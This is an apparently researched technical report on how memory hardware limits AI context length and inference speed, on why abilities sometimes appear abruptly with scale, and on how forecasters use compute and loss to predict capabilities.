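Epoch AI estimates that a year of working experience comes to about 35 million tokens. Stored as a text file, that takes up about 140 MB, which fits on a phone. The KV cache for the same text in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take up more than 11 TB, about 80 times as much as the model itself. The text file can stay on a cheap drive until an agent searches it, but the cache has to be in fast memory for every token the model writes.

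### Why reading memory limits speed

AI systems use three main kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of short wires. Ordinary server memory uses the same type of chip, called DRAM, but an AI chip reaches it through a slower link. Solid-state drives are slower still, but they store more data per dollar and keep it without power.

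*Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed of a current link to server memory as 64 GB per second. The other two speeds in this table are round figures for illustration.

| Memory | Reading speed | Time to read a 328 GB cache once |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, one chip | 10 TB per second | 0.03 seconds |
| Server memory, over a link | 64 GB per second | 5 seconds |
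| Solid-state drive | 10 GB per second | 33 seconds |

With plain attention, a model has to read its whole cache and all its active parameters for every token it writes. Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, has 288 GB of HBM, so two of them can hold the Llama model (140 GB) and the cache of a single million-token session (328 GB). Reading all of this at 10 TB per second per chip takes 23 milliseconds, which allows about 43 tokens per second. Each token requires about 2.8 trillion operations. If each chip performs a quadrillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes only 1.4 milliseconds, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

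Serving many users together solves only part of this problem. The chip can read the parameters once for a hundred users, but it has to read a separate cache for each user because their texts differ. With the Llama model, the chip in this example does about 8 operations for each byte of cache it reads, but it could do 100 in the time it takes to read that byte.

Arithmetic, by contrast, limits how fast a model can read its input, a step called *prefill*, because the model processes thousands of tokens each time it reads its parameters. A million tokens take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 20 seconds for 72 such chips working perfectly together. Nvidia has planned a separate chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* reports that analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects it in early 2027, with 288 GB of HBM in place of the 128 GB of graphics memory in the original design. If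 he is right, the prefill chip will also add to demand for HBM.

### How many long sessions fit in one system

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in a rack of 72, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 20.7 TB of HBM in total. With the Llama model loaded, the rack has room for the caches of 62 sessions of a million tokens each, or about 6,300 sessions of 10,000 tokens each, ignoring working space.

When the rack is full, each chip has to read its entire 288 GB for every round of tokens. This takes 29 milliseconds, so each user gets about 35 tokens per second whether the sessions are long or short. But the rack writes about 2,200 tokens per second in total for long sessions and 220,000 for short ones, so a token in a long session takes about 100 times as much hardware time. Extra capacity alone would let the rack serve more users without making any session faster.

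### Nesov's forecast

In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, used Nvidia's announced products to forecast how much context models would be able to handle. He started from Dario Amodei's suggestion that learning within the context window might be enough for continual learning. At 30,000 tokens a day, 500 days of work come to 15 million tokens, which Nesov thought was more than enough for a model to learn a new job.

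Most models at the time ran on systems with about 1 TB of HBM. Nvidia's new GB200 NVL72 had 14 TB, and the company's roadmap included a 147 TB system, the Rubin Ultra NVL576, for 2027. Nesov expected data centres to have this system in 2028 and models trained on it to follow in 2029.

Nesov added that the work would have to be mostly text, and that reinforcement learning would have to teach models to use such long inputs. The model wouldn't need to recall every word, just as a person can keep the skills they learned from a book they read a year ago. He also said that if usable context failed to improve, the first public negative results would probably appear in 2026.

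His hardware dates now look optimistic. Nvidia planned to give Rubin Ultra 1 TB of memory per package and to put 144 packages in a rack called Kyber, which gives the 147 TB. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* reports that in July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because a large circuit board inside it was hard to manufacture. Nvidia denied the delay, according to Li (2026), *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. In its November results, Nvidia again said its roadmap was on track, but the product it said had shipped was the smaller NVL72.

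Nvidia may also have changed the Rubin Ultra chip itself. *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* (Ohara, 2026) cites several unnamed sources who say that two rounds of prototypes failed because the layer connecting the processors to their memory warped, and that Nvidia then dropped the original design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relays a report that Nvidia has tested versions with only 192 or 256 GB because it may not be able to buy enough HBM.

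| System | HBM | Million-token Llama sessions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 14 TB | about 42 | In use since 2025 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 62 | Shipped in 2026 |
| Kyber, 144 chips with 192 or 256 GB | 28 or 37 TB | 83 or 112 | Nvidia reportedly tested such chips |
| Kyber, as announced | 147 TB | 449 | Planned for 2027, reportedly 2028 |
| Eight linked Vera Rubin NVL72 racks | 166 TB | 505 | Reportedly late or in small volumes |

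(The last row is confusingly also called NVL576. Nvidia gave the name to this system in March 2026.)

If SemiAnalysis is right and the rest of Nesov's schedule holds, data centres would get Kyber in 2029 and models trained on it would appear in 2030. The reported cut in memory would matter more than the delay, because it would leave Kyber with at most about a quarter of the capacity he counted on.

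Usable context has improved, so the negative result Nesov described hasn't appeared. In mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% on MRCR with seven similar passages only for inputs of about 8,000 tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 93 to 94% on an MRCR test of similar difficulty at 256,000 tokens. The two tests may differ, but such differences probably don't explain a 32-fold increase in length.

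The same Qwen model scored only 31 to 41% at 512,000 tokens and 21 to 26% at a million. A lack of memory probably didn't cause the drop, because scores fell just beyond 256,000 tokens, the sequence length used in the final stage of pre-training. Memory capacity alone doesn't rule out 15 million tokens either, since the Llama cache for that many would take 4.9 TB and even a GB200 rack could hold two such caches. Nesov was right that usable context would keep growing, but training seems to have been the first obstacle, and the largest developers still stop at a million tokens.

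### Reading less of the cache

A model that reads only part of its cache for each token can generate text faster on the same hardware. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes a method called Qwen Sparse Attention. A small component, the indexer, groups earlier tokens into blocks of four and keeps one short key for each block. It compares each new token with these keys and picks the 512 blocks that match best. Full attention then covers only the 2,048 tokens in those blocks, plus up to three of the most recent tokens. That is about 0.2% of a million-token context.

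At a million tokens, sparse attention is 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decoding, the stage in which the model writes. The indexer still has to check 250,000 block keys for each token, which is partly why the gain is less than a factor of 500. These figures cover only the attention module. If attention took 80% of the time for each token, making it 4.9 times as fast would make the whole model about 2.8 times as fast. Below 64,000 tokens, the Qwen team reports no speed-up.

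The method seems to do little harm to quality. The team first trained the indexer to imitate the full model's attention weights, then trained both together on about 200 billion tokens. The average score on eight short-context benchmarks was 76.8 with sparse attention and 75.9 with full attention. On MRCR, the sparse version was slightly worse up to 256,000 tokens and better beyond that.

Sparse attention doesn't reduce storage, though, because the model may need any of the blocks for a later token. Recurrent layers do reduce it. With Qwen's ratio of three recurrent layers to each attention layer, the Llama cache for a million-token session would shrink from 328 to 82 GB, and a Vera Rubin rack could hold about 250 sessions instead of 62. If the cache shrank to 2% of its original size, as DeepSeek reports for its V4 models against a similar baseline, the rack could hold about 3,100. That gain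 is several times larger than the gain from replacing Nvidia's current rack with Kyber as announced, but a developer can make it only once.

### Moving parameters to slower memory

Lookup tables don't need HBM, because the row numbers depend only on the text and the software can fetch the rows while the early layers run. Experts in a mixture-of-experts model can't be fetched this early, because the router chooses them from vectors the model has only just computed. Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in server memory and measured an overhead of less than 3%. At two bytes per parameter, the table would have taken up 200 GB of HBM, more than two-thirds of the amount on a Rubin chip.

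The amounts of data are small. Ma and colleagues calculate that a model with tables at two layers reads 5 KB per token at each layer. A system processing 70,000 tokens per second therefore needs 0.7 GB per second, about 1% of the link's capacity. Timing is the harder constraint. If the table feeds the second layer, its rows have to arrive while the first layer runs, which takes about 56 microseconds in their example.

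They measured a larger slowdown than DeepSeek did. Adding the tables reduced throughput by 8% in a model with 4 billion parameters and by 7% in one with 8 billion. Keeping the table in a memory pool shared by several servers, instead of in each server, reduced throughput by only another 0.4 to 1.2%. They used stand-in models because DeepSeek hadn't released Engram's trained parameters, so the slowdown in a large commercial model could be different. Even an 8% slowdown is small for the amount of storage a provider gains.

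A few phrases account for most lookups, so Cheng and colleagues also suggest that a provider could keep the rows for those phrases in fast memory and the rarely used ones on solid-state drives.

### The memory-chip shortage

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same factories, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM. HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* reports that HBM takes at least three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. In September 2026, a Samsung executive said HBM could make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. If total production stayed the same, that would mean about 50% more HBM. New capacity would add to that, but the three companies that make about 90% of the world's DRAM all expect long-term shortages despite major expansions.

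In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that 2027 would be the worst year of the memory shortage and that the shortage would last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company repeated the 2030 forecast with its October results. Long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). HK01 reports that customers have booked everything until 2029, but Ganglani's figure comes from the company's own presentation. New factories take years to build, and a $13 billion SK Hynix factory will open only in 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*).

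A memory maker has an interest in predicting a long shortage while it negotiates contracts. Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* reports that the chief executive of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips, thinks supply could catch up in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. SK Hynix's share price has fallen by half since mid-2026 because investors fear a slowdown in AI spending. Howell (2026) says in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the new factories could eventually produce too much. A shortage in 2027 therefore looks fairly certain, but whether there is still one in 2030 depends on AI companies continuing to spend.

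### What a long session costs

The shortage has already made memory much more expensive. The contract price of a 2 GB DRAM chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü. Yet the price of using AI models has fallen. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had dropped by nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Customers who renewed leases on Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Providers must be getting many more tokens out of each chip, accepting lower margins, or both.

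The price of the hardware gives a rough idea of what a long context costs, which that average doesn't show. *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (2026) cites Bank of America's estimate that a Kyber rack will cost $41.6 million and have 124.4 TB of HBM. The rack could hold 379 Llama sessions of a million tokens each. If it is in constant use for four years, each session costs about $3.10 an hour for the hardware alone. A 10,000-token session would cost about 3 cents an hour, and so would a million-token session with a cache 1% as large. Idle time, electricity and buildings would raise all these costs.

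Bank of America estimates that the rack contains $2.5 million of HBM and $2.8 million of server memory, together about 13% of its total cost. Doubling the price of memory would therefore make the rack only about 13% more expensive. The estimate may be low, since Bank of America values HBM at about $20 per GB and the DRAM contract price was $24 in September. Even if memory's share is higher, AI companies can probably afford expensive memory, but they are limited by how much the factories can make.

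### Which kinds of memory can grow quickly

Written notes and document stores have the most room to grow. A thousand agents with 140 MB of notes each would fill 140 GB, a small part of one large drive. Lookup tables can also grow quickly. At the September contract price, server memory for a table of a trillion parameters at two bytes each would cost about $48,000, and several servers could share one copy. A developer could make its tables ten times as large within a year, although beyond a certain size, further growth seems to add knowledge but not reasoning.

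Experts and caches that a model uses at every step need HBM, which has grown much more slowly. Memory per Nvidia rack rose by about half from the GB200 to Vera Rubin, and Samsung's figures suggest a similar increase in HBM supply for 2027. Context windows grew about 30-fold a year until mid-2025, and HBM growth can't support that rate. If context windows are to keep growing rapidly, most of the growth would have to come from shrinking caches, and DeepSeek has already achieved much of the possible reduction.

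Long chains of thought depend more on how fast chips can read memory than on how much memory they have. At 43 tokens per second, a model with a million tokens of context needs 39 minutes to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Spreading the model and its cache over more chips would shorten this time but take those chips away from other users.

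## Why does a gradual increase sometimes produce a sudden new ability?

The memory in Nvidia's racks grows by perhaps half from one generation to the next, and pre-training loss falls smoothly. But sometimes every model in a family fails at a particular task up to a certain size, and the next one does it well. An *emergent ability* is one that, on a given measure, is near zero in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Forecasters need to know what causes such jumps, because only some causes leave signs in smaller models.

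### The debate over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Some prompting techniques also helped only above a certain size. Asking for a chain of thought, for example, improved answers to math word problems only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

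A model's failure on a test can be misleading. In a test called Word in Context, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded without their proposed design change, using about eight times as much training compute.

The model size at which an ability appeared also varied. Chinchilla passed the threshold on MMLU with a quarter as many parameters as Gopher. Wei and colleagues warned that better training data could lower these thresholds further.

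In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an addition problem has a four-digit answer, and a larger model raises the chance of getting each digit right from 50% to 90%. If only a perfect answer counts, the score rises from 6% to 66%. If each correct digit earns credit, the score rises from 50% to 90%, with models of intermediate size showing a steady increase between the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* reproduces an example from their work in which jumps in accuracy disappear when the chart uses a smoother measure. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

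Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six of their tasks, loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to random. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where answers can't earn partial credit. They also couldn't predict from the improvement in loss at what model size the score would start to rise.

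*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy. It scored models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, using two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values. Both began to improve only when pre-training loss fell below a certain level, just as accuracy did. This supports the idea that new abilities appear at a threshold in loss, which models of different sizes can reach with different amounts of training.

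A sudden jump in an ability can matter in practice even when a finer measure shows smooth improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether such an ability should still count as emergent. For a forecaster, that depends on how people will use the model's output. A tax calculation with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, but a translation with nine correct sentences out of ten may save someone most of the work.

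The disagreement is easier to follow if one separates four possible sources of a jump:

| Source | Why the score jumps | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The metric | The test gives no credit for partly correct answers | The jump disappears when partial answers count |
| Compounding steps | One wrong step ruins the whole task | Accuracy on single steps improves smoothly |
| A new method | The model starts to solve the task in a different way | Continuous measures jump too, and similar training runs either succeed or fail |
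| A resource threshold | The task doesn't fit below a certain amount of memory or depth | Every model below that amount fails, however good its training |

### How small gains compound

If a task needs 50 correct steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the success rate from about 8% to about 61%.

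To find the number of steps H that a model completes without error half the time, set p to the power H equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | All 50 steps correct | Steps completed without error half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 is the largest gain in per-step accuracy in the table, but it hardly changes the chance of finishing a 50-step task. When accuracy is close to 1, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. H is 69 steps at an accuracy of 0.99, 138 at 0.995 and 277 at 0.9975. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress on short tests can therefore seem to slow down while the length of tasks that models complete keeps doubling.

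The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. All three assumptions can fail badly:

- A task may have 49 steps that the model always gets right and one that it can't do. Its average success rate per step is 98%, for which the formula predicts success in 36% of attempts, but the model never completes the task.
- A model may be perfect on half of all tasks and get 90% of the steps right on the other half. Its average is 95%, yet it completes just over 50% of 50-step tasks instead of 8%.
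- A model that is right 95% of the time may notice and repair four out of five of its errors. It then does as well as a model with a success rate of 99% per step and no self-correction.

The last case suggests one way a model could suddenly become able to complete long tasks. A model that learns to run tests and fix the errors they reveal might complete far more 50-step tasks, even if its first attempt at each step is no more likely to succeed.

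### An experiment on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the researchers gave one word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

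All the models except the two smallest, which had 4 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones that had done equally well on the first turn, so a single-turn test would have missed most of the benefit of size.

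The success rate per turn also fell as the task went on, even though a model that added correctly to a wrong total got credit for that turn. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set mix of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect, so the length of the history had little effect on their accuracy. But they made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and another error is a likely continuation of a history full of errors.

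Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so soon, because until then its history contained no errors. The effect matters more for ordinary work, where one mistake doesn't end the task. An agent that introduces a bug early may then write worse code for hours, producing clusters of errors that the independent-step formula doesn't account for. The researchers also found signs of self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks.

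Reasoning removed the effect in this experiment. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to favor correct answers over likely continuations. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

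In a second test, the researchers gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps were independent, these results would imply a success rate per step of 99.81% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length.

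These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is an unusually simple task. It also doesn't require serial steps, since a model could add parts of the list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their results fit the earlier Tower of Hanoi experiments, where models that had the procedure still failed to follow it for long.

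### When a model changes its method

Compounding can turn smooth progress on single steps into a jump, but sometimes the jump comes from a model starting to solve a problem in a new way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that work together to continue repeated text. The first records, for each token, which token came before it. The second finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and copies what came next. Neither head is much use for this without the other, and the ability appears within a short stretch of training.

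Power and colleagues found a more extreme case in *Grokking* (2022). Small networks first memorised the answers to arithmetic problems, and only after a great deal more training did they suddenly begin to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues analysed a network of this kind in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) and found that a general method for solving the problems had been developing gradually inside it before scores on new problems rose. A researcher who knew what to look for could have anticipated the jump, but only by examining the network's internal calculations.

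These examples concern longer training of a single model. The best evidence on increasing model size is in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). In most studies, researchers train only one model of each size, so they can't tell an effect of size from luck. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

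At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Many series with one run at each size showed a similar jump.

A skill can seem to appear suddenly even when the chance of learning it rises steadily with model size. Suppose the chance that a training run learns a skill is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. Someone who trains one model of each size has an 81% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, and the jump is equally likely to come at the medium or the large size.

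The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. Because this loss changes continuously, the scoring method didn't create the split. This is good evidence that each model had either learned a general method for addition or not learned one at all.

The researchers didn't have the resources to train large models hundreds of times, so they took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output stage to random values, and trained them further on news articles and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture of the two. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 reached about 25% or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached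 that level when MMLU made up only 10% of the text.

Random guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so a model that scores near zero isn't giving answers in the required form. The sudden gain in these models came mostly from learning to respond with one of the four options. This may also explain part of the threshold that the earlier study found on MMLU and C-Eval. Such a jump is real, but it is weak evidence that the model has become better at law or physics.

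### Does scale reorganise reasoning?

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes the much broader claim that larger models reason about some subjects differently, not just better. It compares Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on more than 25,000 chains of thought in law, science, mathematics and programming. One of its main measures is the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation among a model's internal vectors.

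| Subject | Dimensions, 8 billion parameters | Dimensions, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Programming | 115 | 92 |

Anderson compares only two model sizes, which is too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one, as he acknowledges. The evidence therefore doesn't support his comparison of the change in law, which he calls "crystallization", to a phase transition such as water freezing. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so a change in training could explain part of the difference.

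The dimensions in the table describe the vectors at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so they show how the model represents a set of legal questions, not how it works through them. The number of questions also limits how many dimensions a set can have. The programming set has only 164 problems, which can't vary in more than 163 dimensions, while the mathematics set has over 7,000 problems. Three of the eight figures are exactly 501, which may also reflect a limit in the calculation.

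Anderson also reports a tenfold "untangling" in law, based on the number of dimensions across all questions divided by the number within a typical chain of thought. This ratio falls from 9.82 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one. Based on the figures in the table, the number of dimensions within a typical chain rose from about 51 to about 280. Most of the change in the ratio therefore comes from individual chains becoming more varied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal reasoning became simpler. Elsewhere, the paper gives the smaller model's ratio as about 1.1, which would leave almost no change to explain.

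Anderson used the problems to study geometry, not to score the models, so the work also doesn't link the change to better legal answers. A convincing test would train models of several sizes from one family, several times each, and measure their accuracy on the same questions. For now, the experiments with many random seeds are much better evidence that models can switch methods, although they used far smaller models and simpler tasks.

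### Resource thresholds

Some tasks are impossible below a certain amount of depth or memory. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the problem's difficulty. Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models to add numbers. One-layer models never learned to add numbers longer than those in training, at any width tested, while some runs with three layers succeeded. A few more runs with different random seeds wouldn't have helped the one-layer models.

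The size of the context window can also create such a threshold. Suppose a model has to find two clauses that contradict each other in a contract of 150,000 tokens. Doubling the window from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens still doesn't let the model process the whole contract at once, but a further increase to 160,000 does.

If the software can divide up the work, though, the threshold mostly disappears, because the model can make up for a smaller window by reading more. The software could cut the contract into three parts of 50,000 tokens and show the model parts 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3. Every pair of clauses would appear together at least once, and the model would read 300,000 tokens instead of 150,000. With a 64,000-token window, the software could use five parts of 30,000 tokens, which make ten pairs and 600,000 tokens of reading.

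The model could use less context by taking notes. It could read the first half of the contract, write down the main obligations in 5,000 tokens, and then read the second half with those notes in view, which takes at most about 80,000 tokens of context. But the notes might omit something important. If each relevant detail from the first half has a 90% chance of being in the notes, the model will have what it needs 90% of the time when the answer depends on one such detail, but only 59% of the time when it depends on five. A larger window lets the model keep more of the original text in view and rely less on its notes, so its success rate would rise gradually with window size.

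Models often use a long context poorly even when the text fits, which also makes the threshold less sharp. A forecaster who expects contract review to become possible when windows reach 150,000 tokens could therefore be wrong in either direction, since notes may make it possible earlier and poor use of long contexts may delay it. A chain of thought can similarly soften a threshold in depth by letting the model spread serial steps over many passes.

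Reducing a model's memory can also cause a sudden loss of ability. Developers often store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, performance can collapse once this compression passes a certain point. Larger models tolerate more compression because they have more redundancy.

### How well can researchers predict a jump?

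Scores followed loss smoothly on only 39% of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and found different patterns on some of them. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, one group's scores changed direction while the other's rose smoothly. The groups had used different models and different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models had losses too similar to show a trend, but the other group's wider range of losses revealed one. Whether an ability appears emergent therefore depends as much on the models and the test as on the ability itself.

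Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to predict scores without assuming any particular curve in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs. The network takes a model's test scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of text, then predicts the model's scores for the rest of the run.

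Across 66 tasks, the new network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to loss. The new network did better even though the researchers gave the usual method the model's actual future loss. It also correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the usual method. About 90% of the reduction in error came from using earlier scores and a more flexible model, and the remaining 10% came from the token probabilities. Average loss didn't help once the network had the earlier scores.

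This method would help a developer decide whether to continue a training run. It is less useful for forecasting models that nobody has started to train, because it needs the first fifth of the run. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, in which the model chooses among given answers, and not on long tasks with many steps. An average error can also hide a missed jump. If the score on one of the 66 tasks unexpectedly rose by 50 points, missing that rise completely would add less than 0.8 points to the average error.

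Forecasts of loss can also be unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They needed to try about 256 combinations of training settings at each size to get an accurate law, and with only 4 they saw no law. Laws fitted to separate sets of 128 runs made similar predictions near the tested sizes but diverged for larger models, mainly because they gave very different estimates of the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size.

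This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion. The researchers compared two places to put a standard rescaling step in a transformer. One design did better over the range of sizes they tested. When they extrapolated each design's results separately, they predicted that the other design would eventually overtake it, but they no longer predicted this when they assumed that both would approach the same final loss.

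### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

If they did, a developer could compare two designs by loss alone, without predicting any particular ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* mostly takes this idea as an assumption from earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), and applies it only to models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues tested it on a few tasks easy enough for very small models, such as school science questions, and found that models of both designs followed the same relationship between loss and accuracy.

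Other experiments contradict the assumption even though their training data stayed the same. In the mixture-of-experts experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, adding experts lowered loss but eventually made mathematics scores worse. The Qwen team's larger lookup tables lowered loss without improving performance in mathematics. The addition experiments also show that a model can do well on familiar material without learning the general skill. The one-layer models perfectly added numbers of the lengths seen in training, but none could add longer ones.

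One reason, Hu and colleagues suggest, is that two models can have the same average loss while one predicts names and dates better and the other predicts the steps of a calculation better. Their results support this idea only modestly, since individual token probabilities accounted for just a tenth of the improvement. But that tenth does show that averaging discards some useful information.

The assumption is therefore probably reasonable for comparing similar designs on questions that resemble the training text. It is much riskier when one model stores far more parameters than another, or when a task requires a general method that the training data don't force the model to learn. Many of the tasks forecasters care about most, such as writing long proofs and working on unfamiliar software projects, require such a method.

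## How should memory and compute enter a forecast of AI capabilities?

Pre-training loss is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear, so forecasters usually use other methods. Some relate test scores to training compute. Others extend the trend in a measure of capability, such as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Others model the causes of progress, including the help AI systems give their developers.

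| Approach | Inputs | Main assumption | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Compute and test scores of many models | Later developers get about as much out of the same compute | Good a few months ahead on most tests, poor in mathematics |
| Capability trend | Scores or task lengths, by date | Whatever drives progress will continue or be replaced in time | Growth has continued, but values from tests overstate success in real work |
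| Causes | Compute, researchers' work, help from AI | The modeller has the right causes and knows how strong they are | Large revisions within months |

Memory is rarely a separate input in these forecasts. A longer context window or a better way of keeping notes usually affects them only by changing a score, a task length or a researcher's productivity.

### Forecasting from training compute

Researchers derive scaling laws for loss from models they train for the purpose. An *observational* scaling law instead uses models that many developers have already released. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses about 100 such models. A few underlying factors explained most of the differences in their benchmark scores, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into those factors.

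*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a score a developer can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, plotted against the logarithm of compute. The fit weights a model one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model one point below it. About 98% of models therefore fall below the curve, which describes what the most successful developers achieve.

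To test whether the curve holds over time, they divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On the hardest problems in MATH, too many new models scored above the curve. The best models with 13 billion parameters scored about 3% on these problems at the start of the data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the best models of that size rose from 15% to 52%.

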